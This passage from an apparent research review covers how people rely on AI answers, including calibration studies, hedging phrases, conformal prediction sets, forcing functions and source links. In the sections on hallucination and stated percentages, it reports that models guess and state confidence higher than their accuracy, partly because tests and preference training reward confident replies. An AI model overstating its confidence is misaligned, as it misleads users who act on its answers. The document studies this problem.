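People who had answered questions felt better understood and accepted more plans, both good and bad. Treating acceptance as a yes-or-no judgement gives an AUC of 0.61 without questions and 0.62 with them, so the questions made people more accepting without making them better at telling good plans from bad ones. This measure is rough because people could also reject a correct plan that didn't suit their taste. Those who had answered questions were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of plans with such a mistake compared with 43% of plans with a mistake elsewhere.

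Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of mistakes in both groups. In ordinary use, a chatbot that asks good questions should make fewer mistakes, which may outweigh the loss of scrutiny. At these acceptance rates, users would accept fewer faulty answers overall if the questions prevented more than a quarter of the faults, since 0.39/0.52 is 0.75. Breda's figures imply that interviewing users reduced the share of missed diagnoses by roughly 40%. The questions would therefore be worth asking if people accepted faulty diagnoses at the same rates as faulty plans to buy a lock, but that is a large assumption. The acceptance rates are also uncertain, because each of Zheng's groups had 90 people.

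Clarifying questions address the information that users leave out, but users still have to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. Accepting more of those suggestions might have helped Bean's participants, who often dropped correct ones, but it would not help the person whom the chatbot wrongly tells to lie down in a dark room.

### Doctors who use language models

Doctors know which symptoms matter and can recognise a sensible diagnosis, so we might expect them to make better use of a model's knowledge. Goh and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) by giving 50 doctors difficult written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Experts graded all the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4.

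*Augmentation or erosion?*, a research review, reports that the trial's median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The last two would be underreliance, like the radiologists' discounting of an AI's predictions. But the trial didn't test any of these explanations. GPT-4 also had the advantage that someone had already examined the patient and written down the findings, so its 92% doesn't show that it could do without a doctor to collect them.

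Other trials have had different results. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence that language models make doctors more accurate in realistic settings as limited and mixed.

### When do people and AI do better together?

An AI can help someone and still leave them worse off than if they had let it do the whole job. If H is a person's performance alone, A the AI's alone and T their performance together, AI helps the person when T > H. Complementarity is the stricter condition that

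$$T>\max(H,A)$$

In Goh's trial, T was 76%, H was 74% and A was 92%, so the doctors and GPT-4 fell well short of complementarity.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare results from different kinds of tasks, such as diagnosing patients and grading essays. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. They found losses in decision tasks and significantly better results in tasks that involved creating something.

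*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people usually made the final decision. Someone good at a task can often spot the AI's mistakes, whereas someone worse at it than the AI may struggle to tell when to overrule it.

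Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. On 100 questions, they disagree about 34 times. The AI is right in 27 of these disagreements and the person in 7. A person who overrules the AI in half of them at random will correct 3.5 of its mistakes and introduce 13.5 new ones. If x is the share of disagreements in which they overrule the AI when it is wrong, and y the share in which they overrule it when it is right, they beat the AI only if

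$$\frac{x}{y}>\frac{A/(1-A)}{H/(1-H)}$$

Here, the person must be almost four times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. If the AI improves to 95%, they must be more than eight times as likely. Better models therefore make complementarity harder to reach, unless people also get better at spotting the remaining errors.

An AI can help its user by signalling which of its answers are doubtful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC. When the AUC was higher, people using the AI were more likely to do better than either they or the AI did alone. An increase of 0.1 in the AUC went with a gain of about 2 percentage points over whichever did better alone.

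The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older AI that sorted cases into categories. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI such as chatbots. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

| Difference in standard deviations | Studies published 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, October 2026 |
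|---|---|---|
| People with AI compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern also holds for generative AI, but the second row for generative AI rests on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly too strict, because whichever of the two scores higher in an experiment may be ahead partly by luck. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

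Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This compares different studies, and tasks that are easy to divide may also be the ones that suit AI. But dividing the work plausibly helps, because a person who does their own part doesn't have to judge every answer the AI gives.

Combining answers afterwards can also work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from both were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because the two made different mistakes. So doctors often know something that a model misses, but much of the benefit of pooling can disappear when a single doctor decides which of the model's suggestions to accept.

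Most experiments also give people little chance to learn when an AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that most didn't tell participants whether their decisions had been right. Studies that gave people both this feedback and the AI's explanations tended to find complementarity, while those that gave explanations without feedback tended to find losses. The studies differed in other ways too, so we would need experiments that vary the feedback to show that it caused the difference.

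## What leads people to use uncertain AI output better?

A remedy for misplaced reliance on AI can make people's beliefs about the AI's answers more accurate, reduce overreliance without raising underreliance by as much, or improve people's final decisions. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. In Steyvers's study, participants judged the answers more accurately when the wording of explanations matched the model's confidence, but they got no more exam questions right.

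Many remedies pass on a signal of doubt from the model to the user, so they can only be as good as that signal.

### Why models give doubtful answers so firmly

Part of the reason is how models learn facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but strangers' birthdays don't follow any. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

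Kalai and colleagues' proof compares writing statements with sorting them into true and false. A model that wrote only true statements could also do the sorting, because it would give true statements a higher probability than false ones. The proof shows that the error rate in writing is at least roughly twice the error rate in sorting. No program can reliably tell correct birthdays from wrong ones when it has barely seen them, so a model that keeps giving birthdays must get some wrong.

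The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for expressing doubt and one gave partial credit.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first outputs "I don't know" for those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and, on average, gets eight more right and scores 68, but it also gives 32 wrong answers.

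Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains on average

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, 75% means three (the paper misprints this as two) and 90% means nine. With a penalty of one point, the cautious model in the example keeps its 60 points and the guesser drops to 36.

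Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises the expected score on these tests, but they don't show that the tests are the main reason models guess. They didn't train a model under the new rule to see whether it guessed less. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* puts more weight on another cause, which is that people prefer confident replies and developers train models on those preferences. It cites research in which models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy better than the percentages they wrote. If so, some information about the model's uncertainty is lost before it reaches the user.

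Some tests already penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one for factual knowledge, and the current version subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, answering 79% of questions correctly for a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%, so when it didn't give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more often than not.

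When two versions of Google's Gemini 4 didn't give the right answer, they gave a wrong one only 4% of the time. Models can therefore decline most of the questions they would get wrong. But this rate doesn't measure a model's knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible rate.

Sometimes people need to know when an answer applies more than how likely it is to be right. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that when rules differed between the four nations of the UK, several models gave one nation's rules as if they applied to all four. If a reader in Scotland is given the English rule, adding "I am 80% sure" would not help, because the reader needs to know that the answer depends on where they live.

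### Can users take a stated percentage at face value?

Users can ask a chatbot how confident it is as a percentage, but the answer is often too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people.

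In one set of questions, the models predicted the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the chance that their prediction would fall within a certain number of years of the truth. By varying that number, the researchers could change the difficulty without changing the subject. When the prediction had to be right to within a year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the chance was 9.6% according to official life tables. Over the whole set, reasoning models' confidence was much closer to their accuracy, averaging 53.5% against an accuracy of 54.2%. The other models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy.

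The same percentage can also mean different things when it comes from different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models 102 questions about charts and tables.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |

GPT-5.6 looks well calibrated here, but this test was easy. On a harder test, where models had to find the relevant documents in a folder full of others, it was right 79% of the time. Sánchez says models in the harder test stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. However, an audit of the grading found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how strictly answers were marked.

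Five of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* would have scored better by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. On the benchmark's four-option questions, that strategy gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better.

A badly calibrated percentage can still be useful for choosing between answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give its chance for each. The model then tried to settle them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or had no clear answer, 87 remained.

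| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated chances of success averaged 62%, but it solved 10% of the problems. An estimate of 50% for every problem would have had a better Brier score. Still, the AUC was 0.71, and the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems should therefore start with those rated highest.

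With only nine solutions, that AUC is uncertain by about 0.2 either way. The method also made overconfidence more likely, because a model asked to pick problems it can probably solve will tend to pick ones where it overestimates its chance of success. The 52-point gap therefore doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

Anyone who records a model's stated chances and the actual results can use that record to correct the model's percentages. In Khaitan's study, a stated chance of 80–89% corresponded to an actual rate of about 38%. But a correction that works for one model and one kind of task may be wrong for another, and a user who asks a chatbot about a sore calf has no such record.

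### Hedges in words

Steyvers's experiments showed that people respond strongly to how certain an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested several dozen opening phrases and measured how often people relied on an answer that began with each one. These are a few of the phrases.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
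| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

An answer that didn't mention certainty was as persuasive as "I'm fairly sure", so a model that leaves out a hedge can mislead people without claiming anything about its confidence. Such words are also imprecise, since "pretty confident" was much more persuasive than "pretty sure" and few people could explain why it should be. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little.

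If nearly everyone rejects answers hedged with a phrase like "I'm not sure," the hedge is useful only when it appears mainly on wrong answers. When it appears on a right answer, most people will reject that answer too.

In a 2024 experiment, "I'm Not Sure, But...", Kim and others tested hedges in AI answers to medical questions and let people look things up elsewhere. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, searching the web made people less likely to agree blindly with the AI and more accurate, but people with the AI searched less and overall did worse than people without it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) conclude from this and similar experiments, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, that some ways of showing uncertainty help people rely on AI appropriately and others don't.

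Percentages are less vague than words, and people can compare them with a threshold for action or combine them with other evidence. But the radiologists who saw an AI's probability gave it far too little weight. People who know little about a subject may instead give it too much. The Association for Psychological Science cites research in which people relied on AI most when it was confident and they weren't. This is sensible if the AI's confidence is accurate. But if it shows 98% confidence whether it is right or wrong, the people least able to notice a mistake will be the most likely to accept it.

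### Lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate

A third way to show uncertainty is to list several possible answers. Conformal prediction builds such a list, called a prediction set, so that it contains the right answer at a rate the designer chooses.

Suppose a clinic has a program that gives each patient with a sore calf a probability for each of four conditions. The clinic knows the true condition of each of nine past patients, and the program had given those conditions probabilities of 90%, 85%, 75%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The clinic wants lists that contain the true condition 80% of the time, so it uses the eighth-highest of these figures, 15%, as its cut-off. For each new patient, the program lists every condition with a probability of at least 15%.

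| | First new patient | Second new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 94% | 62% |
| Harmless cyst | 3% | 20% |
| Blood clot | 2% | 13% |
| Infection | 1% | 5% |
| List shown | Strain | Strain, cyst |

This works because of a simple fact about ranks. If a new patient resembles the old ones, the probability that the program gives their true condition is equally likely to take any place from first to tenth when ranked with the other nine. The list misses the true condition only when that probability comes ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten. In general, with n past cases and a chosen rate of 1 − α, the cut-off is the probability in place

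$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting from the highest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here, k is 10 × 0.8, or 8.

The method works even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the cut-off comes from its past performance. But the 80% is an average across all patients, so the program could list the true condition for nearly everyone with a strain and for hardly anyone with a clot. The rate can also fall if the clinic starts to see a different kind of patient.

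A list can also omit what a patient most needs to know. The second patient's list is longer, which correctly indicates more doubt, but it leaves out a 13% chance of a clot. If missing a clot is nine times as bad as a needless visit, a patient should see a doctor whenever the risk is above 10%, so this one should, but the list doesn't show that. The clinic could raise the rate to 90%, but the cut-off would then fall to 5% and this patient's list would contain all four conditions.

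A randomised trial suggests that such lists can improve decisions as well as beliefs. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. A fixed-length list always shows, say, three options, so its length doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

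This comparison doesn't tell us whether lists are better than percentages. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is unclear how these lists affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty, and that there is no single best way to use one. One doctor might choose only from the list, while another might treat a long list as a reason to order a test.

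### Making people think before they accept

Other remedies are meant to change what the user does. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think harder, such as having to give their own answer before seeing the AI's answer. Medicine and aviation used them long before AI, in checklists and in pauses to consider another diagnosis.

The best-known test with AI, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others, found that steps that force people to think reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). But the steps that worked best were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome, which gives a company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot a reason not to use them.

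Later results are mixed, and making people do more of the work doesn't always make them more careful. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three different forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased or mistaken AI recommendations. The steps were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, presumably the people they are meant to help. Showing people part of the AI's solution made them less likely to accept wrong answers than showing no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked even better.

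Answering before seeing the AI's output could also increase underreliance, because people who have formed an opinion tend to discount advice. However, the order made almost no difference to the AUC of the radiologists who diagnosed prostate cancer.

How much underreliance is too much depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people have to judge whether each of an AI's answers is right or wrong, and a remedy lowers their acceptance of wrong answers by w percentage points and of right answers by r. If the AI is right with probability a, the remedy improves their judgements only if

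$$\frac{w}{r}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If an AI is right 90% of the time, getting people to rely on it less improves their overall accuracy only if reliance on its wrong answers falls more than nine times as much as reliance on its right ones.

In the experiment with DeepSeek R1's answers to entrance-exam problems, people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers 11 percentage points less often than people who read only arguments in favour, and right answers 6 points less often. Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the two-sided explanation would improve judgements only when the model is right less than about 64% of the time. The model was right half the time in the experiment, so the two-sided explanation looked helpful. With a model above that threshold, the same change in behaviour would make judgements worse, unless accepting a wrong answer does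 much more harm than accepting a right one does good.

### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources are more promising because they seem to reduce both kinds of error. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links.

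Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Links made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though they increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did. A remedy with both effects improves judgements however accurate the AI is, so the benefit of links doesn't depend on the experiment's artificially high share of wrong answers.

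People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT treated contradictions as a sign that it was unreliable. The evidence from the main experiment is thin, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems could point out contradictions to users, but this would not help with mistakes that come with a consistent explanation, as an invented court case can.

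Seeing either links or explanations also made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Links can lead to pages that don't support the answer, and someone who doesn't open them may take their presence as proof. In the 2024 experiment on hedges, people rarely clicked on the links.

Whether people check AI output also depends on how much work checking takes. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without the AI. A link to the exact paragraph that supports a claim should therefore help more than a link to a 60-page document, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

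### Who checks, and does checking help?

Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six factual questions, and a chatbot gave them the right answer to three and a wrong answer to the others. Participants could click a button to search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did.

People were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Those who generally trusted chatbots checked less, and those who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were more likely to consult a website. But people were poor at judging which questions those were. Thinking a question was too hard led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. A search button therefore mostly helps people who would have checked anyway, and it doesn't show them which answers need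 checking.

Consulting ordinary websites did not make people more accurate either. This may not hold for other questions, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which web pages disagree. They also took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so people who searched could easily find the same mistake.

People who consulted other AI systems did better, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way to check AI output. But in their analysis, a person was no more accurate on the questions for which they opened more AI sources than usual, so the people who consult several AI systems may simply be better at finding answers. A second model may also have learned from the same misleading pages as the first. Counting its agreement as independent evidence is then a mistake known as correlation neglect.

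Liao and Sundar's test of a verification tool measured only participants' beliefs. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the chatbot's information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was optional for some of them and required for the rest before they could continue. McVerry reports that the icon alone was not enough. People who clicked the button had lower trust, but the tool may not fully explain this, because those in the optional group who chose to click may already have been more suspicious.

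Because all the information was false, the experiment also can't show whether the tool would make people doubt true answers. By the three standards, it provides evidence that people's beliefs about false claims became more accurate, but no evidence about underreliance or decisions.

### Warnings that people learn to ignore

A warning that appears beside every answer can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Michael and colleagues point out, for example, that ChatGPT carries a notice saying it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is true, but like Ben's estimate of 60%, it applies equally to every answer. It takes almost none of the user's time, which also makes it easy to ignore.

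A system could warn users only about answers in which the model has low confidence, but most of these warnings would be false alarms if the model is usually right. Suppose a chatbot gives 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and its warning appears on 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. These rates give an AUC of 0.70, which is about how well many models' own confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The user would see 22 warnings, 3 of them on wrong answers.

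People who check after every warning would spend most of that time confirming right answers, and after a few weeks many would probably stop, as operators do with alarms that usually prove false. The warnings would still be useful, because only 2 of the 78 answers without one would be wrong, or 2.6%, about half the usual rate. A lawyer might check all 22 flagged answers to catch 3 mistakes, while someone looking for a recipe would not. Designers could therefore let users choose how sensitive the warnings should be, just as the threshold for treating a patient depends on the harm of each kind of mistake.

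### Training and feedback

People could also learn to judge AI answers better. In an article, the Association for Psychological Science proposes an exercise in which students ask a chatbot two questions about well-established facts and two about matters that researchers still debate. They ask for a confidence rating each time, then plot confidence against accuracy. The exercise takes little effort and shows students that a chatbot's confidence can differ from its accuracy, but the article reports no test of whether students judge AI answers better or make better decisions afterwards. Four questions are also far too few to measure a model's calibration.

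General knowledge about chatbots may help. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were more familiar with AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and no worse when it was right. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. But the researchers didn't test whether teaching people about chatbots helps, and participants rated their own familiarity. In the experiments with law-school logic problems, people who rated themselves higher didn't score better.

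Feedback on whether each answer was right has stronger support, because researchers have measured its effect on decisions. It may have helped people reject wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but they were also paid for right answers. The reanalysis of 74 studies linked feedback to complementarity (people and AI together doing better than either alone) when people also saw explanations.

Outside the laboratory, feedback takes a lot of work because somebody has to find out the right answer. People also learn slowly from feedback when an AI is usually right. A person who checks 20 answers from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time will find one mistake on average, and has a 36% chance of finding none. Those who find none may conclude that they can stop checking.

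A training course can teach people when an AI tends to be wrong by showing them many more of its mistakes than they would normally see. Radiologists, for example, could practise on cases where the AI went wrong and learn what those cases have in common. But the course also has to teach them how rare such cases are, or they will expect too many mistakes and overrule the AI when it is right.
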